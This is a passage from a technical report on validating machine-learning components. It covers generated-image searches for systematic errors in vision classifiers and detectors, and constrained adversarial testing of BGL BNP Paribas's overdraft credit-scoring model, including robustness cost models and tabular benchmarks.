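The engineer first writes the ODD as a list of attributes, each with a set of values. For pictures of cars, these might be five colours, five backgrounds and four body types. A subgroup $z$ takes one value from each set, such as a red van in a desert. This example has 100 subgroups, and each added attribute multiplies that number by how many values it has. The main experiment used viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 subgroups.

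Combinatorial testing, an established method for conventional software, reduces that number. Suppose an inspection line has dim or bright lamps, a slow or fast belt, and matte or shiny parts. Four of the eight combinations are enough to make every pair of values occur together: dim, slow and matte; dim, fast and shiny; bright, slow and shiny; bright, fast and matte. These four tests would miss a failure that occurs only with a dim lamp, a fast belt and a matte part. Metzen and colleagues therefore covered every combination of three values, which took 1,230 of the 18,720 subgroups but could still miss a failure that occurs only when four particular values combine.

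The software then inserts each subgroup's values into a sentence, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". Stable Diffusion, a program that produces images from text, makes 16 images from the sentence, and the classifier under test assigns each one a probability $f(y\mid x_i)$ of showing the correct class $y$. PromptAttack ranks the subgroups by

$$s(z)=\operatorname*{median}_{i=1,\dots,16}\big(1-f(y\mid x_i)\big),$$

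with the highest score first. Metzen and colleagues use the median because Stable Diffusion sometimes draws the wrong thing, and a few bad images would distort a mean.

The median can hide failures, though. If a component gets 5 of the 16 images badly wrong but is confident and correct on the other 11, the median comes from the correct ones, and a subgroup with a 31% error rate looks harmless. The subgroup rises in the ranking only if the component also becomes less sure of the images it gets right.

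The ranking also assumes that each image has a clear right answer. Metzen and colleagues' definition subtracts the errors that even an ideal classifier would make on a subgroup because its images are ambiguous. They cannot measure these errors, so they choose conditions in which there should be close to none. That would be harder when testing Renault's weld inspection, because nobody can tell from the dimmest photographs whether the weld is sound.

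### Planted errors and a misread minivan

Nobody knows in advance which systematic errors a classifier has, so it is hard to check whether a search finds them. Metzen and colleagues therefore built classifiers with known errors. They used CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one mathematical space, where a picture lies close to its description. Their basic classifier chose between "car" and "truck" by which word lay closer to the image. They then added a hidden rule that made it call a car a truck if the picture matched a chosen colour, background and body type.

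They planted 20 such errors, one at a time, among the 100 car subgroups. With at least 16 images per subgroup, PromptAttack ranked the planted subgroup at or very near the top. An older version of Stable Diffusion worked much better than two newer ones because it followed the descriptions more closely. Pictures made with only five refinement steps were visibly poorer but still good enough. But each planted error depended on a combination of attributes that the search covered, so the experiment gives little evidence about errors that depend on something else.

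The researchers also checked how well the generated images covered the subgroups. When they prompted Stable Diffusion with just "a car", some subgroups made up fewer than one in 10,000 images. When they named each subgroup in turn, every subgroup made up at least one in 200. CLIP classified about 89% of the images as showing the requested combination.

In the main experiment, Metzen and colleagues searched for minivans that five ImageNet classifiers would mistake for other vehicles. For the small orange minivan in the snow, VGG16, a 2014 network design, labelled 25% of the images as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B, from 2022, labelled 1% that way. ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowplows, but changing only one attribute of a plain minivan picture did not mislead it. The researchers suggest that the network associates orange vehicles and snowy forests with snowplows, and that a rear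 view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plough. A similar search over pictures of people found a group, described by age, sex, origin and hair, that another classifier labelled as apes in up to 25% of images.

Because ConvNeXt-B recognised almost all the generated minivans, Metzen and colleagues argue that the pictures did show minivans. They also picked 16 real photographs from a large web collection that matched the snowplow description. VGG16 got 8 wrong and ConvNeXt-B got 6 wrong.

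The photographs confirm the weakness, but not the size of the difference between the models. ConvNeXt-B looked 25 times safer than VGG16 on generated images but was barely better on photographs. Sixteen photographs is a small sample, but a model with a true error rate of 1% would almost never get six of them wrong. On this evidence, an engineer could use PromptAttack to decide which conditions to photograph, but not to choose between two models.

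### Street scenes and a ten-degree turn

A text prompt cannot reliably place a car at a given angle. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, therefore split the work among several models. One cuts a car out of a real photograph, another recolours it while keeping its edges, and a third redraws it from a chosen angle. The software then resizes and positions the car, and a last model paints a street or a beach around it. The whole process takes about 50 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, so 100 subgroups of 16 images would need most of a day.

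They tested object detectors, which both find and name the things in an image. The table gives the share of generated cars on plain backgrounds that four detectors got wrong, in per cent:

| Generated car | FCOS | RetinaNet2 | FasterRCNN2 | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow sports car from the side | 31 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pink smart car turned by 90° | 100 | 55 | 19 | 38 |
| Black sports car turned by 90° | 90 | 96 | 94 | 83 |
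| Average over all subgroups | 30 | 17 | 27 | 7 |

YOLOv5x6 had by far the lowest average but still missed 83% of the black sports cars. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the pictures are sound because most errors affected mainly one detector. The black sports car is an exception, because every detector they list for it failed on at least 83% of the images. The detectors may share a weakness, or the images may be bad pictures of a car.

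Small changes often removed an error. FCOS classified a purple coupe in fog as a suitcase in all 16 images with the car at −80°, but as a car in all 16 at −70°. A test at a few fixed angles, like Renault's, could easily miss such an error. The component's maker also needs to know how often a car appears at that angle, because such a narrow subgroup may be too rare to matter.

SCROD places one car in the middle of the picture. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) introduces its successor, BEV2EGO. This method starts from a bird's-eye plan of a road with two cars, so one can partly hide the other. YOLOv5x6 had the best score on a standard collection of photographs, but across 1,200 generated scenes it did worse than FasterRCNN2, with a miss score of 31.5 against 11.2 (lower is better). Both scores are averages over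 all the scenes, not worst-case results. Image size may explain part of the gap, since YOLOv5x6 was trained on images 1,280 pixels wide and the published example scenes are at most 512 pixels wide.

### The worst tenth of production

PromptAttack generates equally many images for every subgroup. Its results therefore cannot show how much a weakness matters in use, which depends on the operational profile. Suppose a factory knows the following:

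| Condition | Share of production | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 70% | 1% |
| Evening light | 20% | 2% |
| Shiny parts | 8% | 5% |
| Shiny parts in evening light | 2% | 30% |

The average error rate is $0.7\times1+0.2\times2+0.08\times5+0.02\times30=2.1\%$. A tester who took equally many images from each row would get 9.5%. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, criticises combinatorial testing because it covers the conditions but ignores how often they occur, so the resulting accuracy is not what a customer would see. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the written ODD and drawing test cases in those proportions.

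The tester can also calculate the error rate for the worst tenth of production. This tenth consists of the 2% with a 30% error rate and another 8% with a 5% error rate, so its error rate is $(0.02\times30+0.08\times5)/0.1=10\%$. The worst fiftieth contains only the 2% group, so its error rate is 30%.

Li and colleagues calculate this quantity, the $R_{\text{sub}}(\alpha)$ of the first section, for groups $Q$ defined by a chosen set of attributes $Z$. With $\mu(Z)$ for the expected loss at given values of the attributes, here the error rate in each row, it satisfies

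$$W_\alpha=\max_{Q:\ \text{share}\,\ge\,\alpha}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\mu(Z)]=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The expression on the right is conditional value at risk, which investors use for the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. It replaces a search over every possible group with a search for one number, the cut-off $\eta$ between ordinary and bad conditions. For the factory and $\alpha=0.1$, a cut-off of 5% gives $0.05+10\times0.02\times(0.30-0.05)=0.10$, the same 10%.

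Someone has to choose $\alpha$. In an example about blood thinner doses, Li and colleagues use 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients over 50, so that the guarantee covers every group of that size. A manufacturer could use the share of its rarest product variant. It could also start from the error rate it accepts. If it accepts up to 5%, $W_\alpha\le5\%$ holds down to an $\alpha$ of about 27%, so any mixture of these conditions that makes up at least about 27% of production is acceptable, but smaller ones may not be.

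The result depends heavily on which attributes $Z$ contains. If they described each part completely, including the correct verdict, the worst group would include every error before any correctly judged part. For any model with an average error rate of 2.1%, the worst tenth would then have an error rate of 21% and the worst fiftieth 100%. With no attributes, every group would have the average rate. The formula is informative only when the attributes are ones an engineer would regard as conditions.

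Nobody observes $\mu$ directly, because each photograph yields only a right or wrong verdict. Li and colleagues use part of the data to train a second model that predicts the loss from the attributes. They then average the worst predictions on the rest and correct for the second model's mistakes. The estimate needs photographs from normal production, so it doesn't measure performance under conditions absent from them. PromptAttack could at least imitate such conditions.

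### Pixel attacks and failures that the line can produce

The attacks in the RobustBench section also search for failures, but among pixel changes that would hardly ever occur on a production line. An orange minivan in the snow can drive past a camera on any winter day. Engineers can also describe this case in a sentence, so they can collect more examples, retrain the component or exclude the condition from the ODD.

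Some evidence suggests that retraining helps. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate images of the subgroups where a model fails, use a vision-language model to discard unsuitable ones, and retrain the model on the rest. They report significantly fewer errors on rare cases without new failures elsewhere. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) looked for photographs in which vision-language models report an object that is not there. They used generated images to find misleading scenes, then gathered similar real photographs. The search produced more than 19,000 clusters with 950,000 photographs, and fine-tuning one model on the clusters found for it reduced the error. The *DASH* result is more useful to a manufacturer because its failures occur on real photographs.

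Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, examined the boundary between the two kinds of failure. They started from the manifold, the small fraction of possible pixel arrangements that a process can produce. In a collection of handwritten letters, for example, some background pixels never change, so an attack that brightens them leaves the manifold.

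To measure this, they built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated within fixed limits, so that they knew the manifold exactly. For each image altered by a pixel attack, they searched for the closest image that this process could have produced. It was almost always the original letter, so practically the whole change lay outside the manifold.

They then searched inside it. A generator $\operatorname{dec}$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ (rotation, size and so on) into an image, and the attack changes those numbers instead of the pixels:

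$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}\ L\big(f(\operatorname{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big),$$

where $\eta$ now limits the change to each number. The search used the same kind of gradient steps as a pixel attack and did find errors, though they were harder to obtain. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8. With more training images, the ordinary test error and the success of this attack fell together, while the success of pixel attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply ordinary errors that a search has found. For a manufacturer, it follows that a high robust accuracy on RobustBench is poor evidence about failures in normal operation. The search method does not decide which kind of failure a test finds, since gradients can look for the worst lamp setting as easily as for the worst pixels.

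The border is hard to draw in practice for two reasons. First, a change inside the manifold can alter the correct answer, as when a 5 gradually turns into a 6. Stutz and colleagues count only images that still belong to the original class, and checking that on real parts takes a human or a reliable rule. Second, the border is only as accurate as the generator that defines it. Most of their on-manifold images of faces were not very realistic, so it is unclear which side of the border they lie on.

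An on-manifold example is also a single image, and a model may handle all the images near it correctly. The detector, by contrast, failed on all 16 versions of the purple coupe.

### Whether a generated picture can replace a photograph

BEV2EGO's developers tried to measure the gap between generated and real scenes. They cut cars out of real photographs, pasted them together so that one partly hid the other, and checked whether detectors got worse in the same way as on generated images. The rank correlation was 0.91. But the test covered only side views of cars and one attribute, how much of the car was hidden, and the comparison images were also composites.

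Even a matching error rate is not enough, according to Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. A steering model might give the same angle for a real road and its generated twin while relying on the lane markings in one and on a flaw in the sky in the other. For each picture, they looked for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount, and mapped where that change fell. They then compared the maps of real and generated scenes for ten image generators and three driving models. The similarity of the maps had at most a weak and inconsistent relation to the similarity of the outputs or the pictures. The maps are noisy approximations, but the result is a reason to distrust a generator that has passed only a comparison of outputs.

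The generated images can also have wrong labels. If the generator draws a pickup when asked for a minivan, the test counts the correct answer "pickup" as an error. Using the median protects against a few such images, but not if most images in a subgroup have the wrong content. Metzen and colleagues concede that there is no reliable way to detect this without a human check.

Human checks have given mixed results. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which changes the conditions in existing photographs, people found that only 1 of 300 images had lost its original label. For driving scenes, they judged the pedestrians preserved in 84.6% of cases. With 13 usable answers, that probably means 2 pedestrians were lost, but a missing pedestrian is the worst possible labelling error in a test of pedestrian detection. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) reports that 5 of the 76 generated driving images it compared with the original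 (6.58%) caused detection failures, and that some images contained unnatural text or uneven road markings. The sample is too small to show whether these flaws caused the failures. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also measures how often human judges cannot decide whether the label still holds, which is a sign that an image may lie outside the ODD.

PromptAttack tests only the attributes someone lists, so it will miss condensation on the lens if nobody includes it. Some patterns, such as a particular arrangement of parts, are also hard to describe in a sentence. Boreiko and colleagues expect SCROD to work for objects that are common in the generator's training data, which presumably include cars but not one manufacturer's rear-axle welds. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weißl and Stocco (2026) still describe test generators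 based on generative AI as offering limited fine control and limited insight into the causes of a failure.

### Searching the photographs a plant already has

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) take attributes from the ODD, use CLIP to label each photograph in an existing test set with them, and search for combinations of attributes on which the tested model makes many errors. They avoid generated images because these may differ from what the camera delivers. CLIP labels clear portraits well but does worse with pedestrians who are far away, poorly lit or half hidden, so the resulting groups are partly wrong.

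The effect on the error rate can be large. Suppose a component errs on 30% of images in evening light and 1% of the rest, but only 60% of the images that CLIP labels as evening are correctly labelled. The measured error rate for "evening" is $0.6\times30+0.4\times1=18.4\%$, so the weakness looks much smaller than it is. If the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the component's, the true rate follows from

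$$p(e\mid S)=\frac{p(e\mid C)\,q-p(e\mid \neg C)\,(1-p)}{p+q-1},$$

where $C$ means that CLIP assigned the label, $S$ that it is true, $p$ is the share of assigned labels that are right and $q$ the share of images without the label that rightly lack it. With $q=0.99$, the error rate among images without the label is about 1.3%, and the formula recovers 30%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the mistakes are not always unrelated. Blur, for example, can mislead both models at once. Someone must also label a sample by hand to find $p$ and $q$.

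Other methods group the errors before naming them, so nobody has to list the attributes. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) convert each test image into numbers with a model like CLIP, subtract the average for its class to emphasize the surroundings over the object, cluster the results, and have a language model describe each cluster. The method recovered disturbances that the researchers had added to photographs of dogs. On military vehicles, it grouped the images by their surroundings, and several groups received overlapping descriptions. The researchers do not consider the method ready for fully automatic validation. Inspection with a fixed camera, where the background is nearly the same in every image, is probably closer to the military case.

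Research is also moving to units finer than the whole image. *GH-ESD* (2025) searches for errors on individual objects and provides an expert-annotated benchmark of real failures. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works with models that predict named concepts before the final class, so the tester can trace a group of errors to the concept the model got wrong.

These searches also all compare many small groups, so some will look bad by chance. If a component had a true error rate of 5% in all 1,230 subgroups of the minivan test, with 16 images each, about nine subgroups would show four or more errors, a rate of at least 25%. A bad subgroup can also be missed, since one with a true error rate of 30% would show two errors or fewer about one time in ten. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns of false discoveries in small samples and tests statistical corrections for them.

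This is easy to fix with generated images, because the tester can make several hundred new ones for the subgroups at the top of the list, as Metzen and colleagues did for the minivans. With photographs, the plant may have only a dozen examples of the rare condition and must wait for more or stage them. The section on machine-safety certification covers how many examples the plant would need to support a failure rate.

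## Credit scoring at BGL BNP Paribas: whether and how to test against an attacker

Unlike a weld inspection error caused by dim lighting, an error by a bank's software can profit a customer. The bank therefore has to account for people who shape their data to get a payment approved that should be refused.

BGL BNP Paribas, a major bank in Luxembourg, uses a machine-learning component to decide on overdrafts, payments that take a customer's account below zero. *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The component receives 46 fields about each request, including the amount, the account balance and figures from the customer's history, and either approves the payment or recommends refusal. An employee reviews every recommended refusal and may overrule it. Approvals go through without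 review, and the bank finds out later whether the customer repaid. The model is a random forest that combines the answers of 500 decision trees. On 125,000 requests kept out of training, its accuracy was 80% and its AUROC 0.88.

An attacker therefore needs only a wrong approval, because the bank then pays out at once, while a wrong refusal goes to an employee. Anne Goujon of BGL says on the website of SnT, a University of Luxembourg research centre that tested the component with the bank, that people's livelihoods and savings depend on such tools. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and has rules on adversarial examples, which the section on machine-safety certification covers.

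### Who can reach a company's model

Critics had long complained that academic attacks assume too much access, but nobody knew how much access companies give. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed the people who build the systems, using an anonymous questionnaire with 43 questions. Between April and July 2023, they recruited participants through social media and professional chat groups, without requiring a background in security. Of the 271 practitioners who took part, 201 answered every question.

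The researchers then checked how often an outsider would have the access that six much-studied attacks need. The table splits evasion in two, because an attacker who knows the whole model works differently from one who can only send it inputs:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Practitioners whose systems give enough access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters training data to make the model worse | 6.6% |
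| Backdoor | Plants a trigger in the training data and uses it later | 4.7% |
| Evasion, model known | Alters an input to get a wrong answer | 4.1% |
| Evasion, model unknown | The same, by trial and error | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Copies the model from its answers | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Reads properties of the training data out of the model | 4.8% |

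Grosse and colleagues call all six attacks relevant because each is possible somewhere, but outsiders usually have limited access. About a third of the practitioners (32.8%) let outsiders only send inputs and see outputs, and a quarter (25.1%) give them no access at all. The overdraft component roughly fits the first group, since a customer can submit a request and see whether the payment goes through, though the employee, not the model, may have approved it.

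Researchers were most generous to the attacker in the number of queries they allowed. Of 11 published evasion attacks on unknown models, 8 needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of the practitioners set a limit in that range, while 15.5% allowed fewer than 100 and 36.5% allowed none. But about 24% allowed more than 1,000 or set no limit, and all 8 attacks would work on their systems. Most poisoning papers also assume a rare situation, in which the attacker controls 10% to 30% of the training data. At most about 11% of practitioners take that share of their data from public sources.

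Only 4.8% of the sample, about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance, so these percentages describe industry at large and are weak evidence about banks. The practitioners also reported their own exposure. Outsiders may have access they don't know about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure could be higher.

They also found that practitioners who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders less access. In a smaller study, however, security knowledge was linked to concern. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with an education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on models, whereas a background in machine learning made no detectable difference. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and neither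 security link (p = 0.017 and 0.035) would be significant after the usual correction for six comparisons. Five of the 12 said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in their own machine-learning projects.

Kakkad and colleagues had 15 students attack two small programs, one of them a shop's chatbot whose training data they could poison with misleading messages. Afterwards, more of the students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. They had volunteered as security enthusiasts, however, so they were already receptive. The two studies suggest that a bank should not leave the question of attackers to its data scientists alone, since they may never raise it.

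### When a robust model pays for itself

Robust models usually give up some accuracy on ordinary inputs, as the section on RobustBench described, so attacks must be frequent or expensive enough to justify the loss. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this into a calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model loses, and $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. The two models then cost the same when

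$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a p(1-A+z).$$

The left side is the ordinary model's everyday errors plus all the attacks. The right side is the robust model's everyday errors plus the attacks that get through anyway. Subtracting the everyday errors common to both sides and collecting the terms in $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z^*=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

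If both kinds of error cost the same, the denominator is $c_n$ and $z^*=pA$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and the attack rate is 1%, $z^*$ is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model is then worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%, which few robust models achieve.

In lending, a successful attack and an ordinary error rarely cost the same. Raff and colleagues point out that a customer who gets a loan by an honest mistake may repay it, or a court may make them, while a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, then $z^*=0.95/1.99$, or about 48 points, and a robust model with only 47% accuracy would break even.

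The 48-point figure is suspect because it implies that a robust model with 47% accuracy could be worth using, when a coin toss does better on a yes-or-no question. Under these assumptions, the ordinary model loses the equivalent of about 1.05 ordinary errors per request, nearly all of it from attacks. If a fifth of the ordinary requests deserve refusal, a bank that refused everybody would lose only about 0.79. The 48 points therefore show that nobody should run the ordinary model unattended under those conditions, not that a terrible robust model is worth using. Sending more requests to an employee may be the better remedy.

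Training costs make robustness harder to justify. Raff and colleagues put the extra computation at 100 to over 1,000 times that of ordinary training. If $D_R$ is this premium per prediction and the two error costs are equal, a robust model pays only when

$$c_n>\frac{D_R}{Ap-z}.$$

Suppose the premium is 5 cents per request and the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy. Then $Ap-z$ is 0.0045, and an error must cost more than about €11 to justify the premium. If the loss of accuracy $z$ exceeds $Ap$, the premium is not justified, whatever an error costs.

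The assumption about attacks is the weak spot. Raff and colleagues call it optimistic themselves. Even the best model on RobustBench errs about four times as often on attacked images as on unchanged ones. Their other assumption, that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, errs the opposite way. A better formula has a separate symbol for each: $u$ for the share of attacks that succeed on the ordinary model and $s$ for the share that succeed on the robust one. The same subtraction then gives

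$$z^*=\frac{c_a}{c_n}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot(u-s).$$

The bank can estimate the cost ratio from its losses, but it can measure $u$ and $s$ only by testing. The values will be wrong if the test uses impossible inputs.

Raff and colleagues advise most companies to try cheaper defences first, such as making outsiders identify themselves, adding human-written rules that are hard to get around, and retraining regularly so that successful attacks stop working. They also recommend auditing a random sample of predictions to estimate $p$. In one of their cases, criminals in China used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million. They think a different identity check would have protected the office far better than a more robust model. They name banks among the exceptions to their advice, because the rewards for attackers are high and the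 attacks never stop.

### Why image attacks produce impossible customers

PGD, the stepwise attack described in the section on RobustBench, always produces a possible image as long as each pixel stays within the allowed range. On loan data, it can produce an impossible record. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) attributes this difficulty to categorical fields, fields that cannot change, and relations between fields.

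All of these occur in the overdraft component. An attacker can influence only 16 of the 46 fields. The other 30 include bank-assigned ratings and totals built up over months. A risk grade must be a whole number from 1 to 10, and the requested amount must exceed the balance, because otherwise there is no overdraft. The bank's real fields are confidential, so Ghamizi and colleagues illustrate the relations with stand-ins of similar complexity. One is the debt ratio, which equals monthly repayments divided by monthly income. A customer who earns €3,000 and repays €900 has a ratio of 0.30. An attack that treats the fields like pixels might set income to €3,050, repayments to €880 and the ratio to 0.24. The first two changes are believable, but together they give a ratio of 0.289, so no customer can have all three figures.

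Relations can also link payments made at different times. Melo (2023) explains in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* that developers of card-fraud models often replace the raw payments with totals and averages. If a thief makes four payments of €50 and one of €400, the average is €120. Cutting the large payment to €300 lowers the average to €100 and changes every other figure calculated from that payment. The thief can't lower the average directly, so a sound attack has to change the payment and recompute those figures.

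Ghamizi and colleagues tried an existing attack on the bank's forest. It flips the decisions of individual trees until the forest changes its answer. The attack succeeded in 75% of cases, but none of the altered requests obeyed the bank's rules. Reporting 75% would have alarmed the bank without cause, while discarding the impossible requests and reporting 0% would have led to the component being declared safe. Neither figure is useful, because the attack never searched among the requests that a customer could make.

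### Searching among possible customers

A constrained attack needs rules that a program can compute with. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) proposed a general framework in which the tester writes each rule as an equation or inequality between fields. The software turns the rule into a penalty that is zero when the request obeys it and grows with the size of the violation. For a rule $a\le b$ the penalty is $\max(0,a-b)$, and for $a=b$ it is $|a-b|$. In the example above, the debt ratio has a penalty of $|0.24-0.289|$, or about 0.05.

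The framework has two ways of searching. One adds the penalties to the formula for PGD:

$$\max_{x'}\;\Big[L(f(x'),y)-\sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x')\Big].$$

The attack now optimises for a wrong answer and a valid request at the same time. It needs a gradient, which a random forest doesn't have because the forest's output changes in jumps.

The other way is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many altered copies of a request and scores each on whether it gets the wrong answer, how little it differs from the original and whether it breaks any rules. It then keeps the best copies, combines their fields and makes further random changes. The search requires knowledge of what the fields mean but not of how the model works inside. Ghamizi and colleagues had already used this kind of search on the bank's forest, with a larger overdraft as an additional goal. They also tried turning a whole forest into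 logical formulas and using a solver to look for a valid attack. On a public credit data set with half as many fields, the solver had found nothing after 20 hours.

In *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, a thesis written with the bank, Simonetto (2024) reports that PGD with only penalties added was a weak attack, while the genetic search worked on all four tasks tried. The thesis then improves the gradient attack so that it adjusts its own step size, as AutoAttack does, and after each step repairs fields that depend on others, for instance by recalculating the debt ratio from the new income. The final version runs the gradient attack and then the genetic search, and is up to five times faster than the search alone.

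*CaFA* (2025) replaces hand-written rules with rules extracted from the data, by looking for relations that no existing record breaks. It also estimates how much effort each change would take an attacker. On a collection of phishing websites, PGD produced a valid and successful attack in 67.1% of cases with the extracted rules and in 3.3% without them. The paper's strongest attack, designed for tables from the start, fell only from 87.6% to 77.7% without the rules. Rules learned from data are guesses, though, because a relation that holds in every record so far may not be a real constraint, and an attacker may be the first to break it.

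### What the searches found at the bank

Ghamizi and colleagues' genetic search against the overdraft forest succeeded for 8.45% of the real overdrafts and produced about 13,000 valid altered requests from them. They then retrained the forest with these requests included and repeated the attack under similar conditions, and it failed.

These figures change the break-even calculation. If 1% of requests are attacks and each does as much damage as 100 ordinary errors, a robust model can lose up to 48 points of accuracy and still be worth using, according to Raff's model. If only 8.45% of attacks succeed on the ordinary model and none on the retrained one, the formula with $u$ and $s$ lowers that limit to about 8.5 points. A robust model that loses 3 points of accuracy is then worth using when attackers send more than about one request in 280. If every attack succeeded, one in about 3,000 would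 be enough.

The 8.45% could be too high or too low. A genetic search tries many candidates, and a customer cannot submit thousands of trial overdrafts without somebody noticing, so a real attacker without a copy of the model would probably do worse. But a stronger search might find valid attacks that this one missed, including attacks on the retrained forest, which resisted the attack that supplied its new training examples.

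Simonetto later ran the combined attack on neural networks trained with 1,093,587 of the bank's records, which carry the labels "accepted" and "rejected". The attack started only from cases that the model should reject, since those are the ones an attacker would want to alter. The table shows the percentage of such cases that each network still rejected, before and after the attack. In the last column, the developers trained the network on attacked records and on synthetic ones from a generator:

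| Network | Ordinary training | Trained on attacked records | Attacked and synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 74.3 → 43.3 | 75.8 → 75.5 | 77.4 → 74.8 |
| STG | 73.4 → 73.0 | 77.5 → 77.4 | 39.2 → 39.2 |
| TabNet | 78.3 → 26.2 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| TabTransformer | 23.6 → 19.2 | 13.6 → 10.5 | 72.5 → 70.2 |
| VIME | 73.9 → 8.1 | 72.7 → 1.2 | 74.3 → 31.9 |

The thesis highlights the result for RLN, whose robust accuracy rose from 43.3% to 75.5% with almost no change in ordinary performance. The share of attacks that succeed therefore falls by 32 points. If 1% of inputs are attacks and a successful attack costs the bank as much as an ordinary error, the bank could accept a loss of up to 0.3 points of ordinary accuracy in exchange. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much, it could accept a loss of about 32 points.

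The other results in the table are less encouraging. After the same training, VIME caught 1.2% of the attacked cases, fewer than before. TabNet learned to accept almost everything, which is why it looks perfectly stable, with no loss under attack. STG hardly needed a defence, and synthetic records ruined its performance. A bank that read in a paper that adversarial training works for tables, and applied it to whichever network it already had, would have been about as likely to harm the network as to improve it. Simonetto concludes that the thesis's claims about defences hold for only some of the bank's networks.

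Accuracy over all cases would have hidden some of this. Two versions of the STG network had nearly the same accuracy, 66.2% and 66.3%, but the first found 74.6% of the cases it should catch and the second found 11.5%. Simonetto therefore measured ordinary performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 for a model that ignores its input, however unbalanced the classes are.

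### Two benchmarks for tables

Results that vary so much between networks call for a common test, and Simonetto's thesis includes one, called TabularBench. It follows RobustBench in offering a leaderboard and a collection of finished models, with the combined constrained attack in place of AutoAttack. The data sets had to be public, real and equipped with known relations between their fields, and only five passed:

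| Data set | Task | Records | Fields | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Loan requests | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| CTU | Network traffic from hijacked computers | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| WiDS | Survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |
| Malware | Malicious software | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
| URL | Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |

The leaderboard includes more than 200 models, covering five network designs and 14 training methods. On these data, training on attacked records together with synthetic ones generally beat training on attacked records alone. This held only in part on the bank's own data, as the table above shows, which suggests that a public ranking is only a partial guide to how methods will perform on a company's own data.

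TabularBench limits the size of each change by its $\ell_2$ distance. Simonetto admits that nobody has compared the various ways of measuring a suspicious change with human judgement. For a loan application, distance is a poor measure of how hard a change is to make. Raising a declared income by 10% is easy if the lender never asks for a payslip, but requires a forged document if it does. The thesis also does not rank random forests, though the bank uses one. It ranks five designs, all neural networks, which Simonetto considers about as accurate as the best tree-based method on these tasks.

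Silva, Maia and colleagues present AURORA, the newest tool in this line, in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (November 2026). AURORA runs several attacks on a model, penalises impossible results and reports a score from 0 to 100. They tested it on a model that recognises network intrusions with 99.74% accuracy from four fields, two of them categorical.

One attack, built for images, changed the model's answer on 81.8% of 1,000 samples when the researchers let it alter the fields freely. Software stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, but the attack had put numbers as high as 247,739 in those places. When the tool forced the results back into valid form, the success rate fell to 42.9%. Valid attacks are not always weaker, though. An attack designed for tables changed 89.2% of the answers while keeping the data valid, and it took 0.17 seconds, compared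 with more than three minutes for the image attack.

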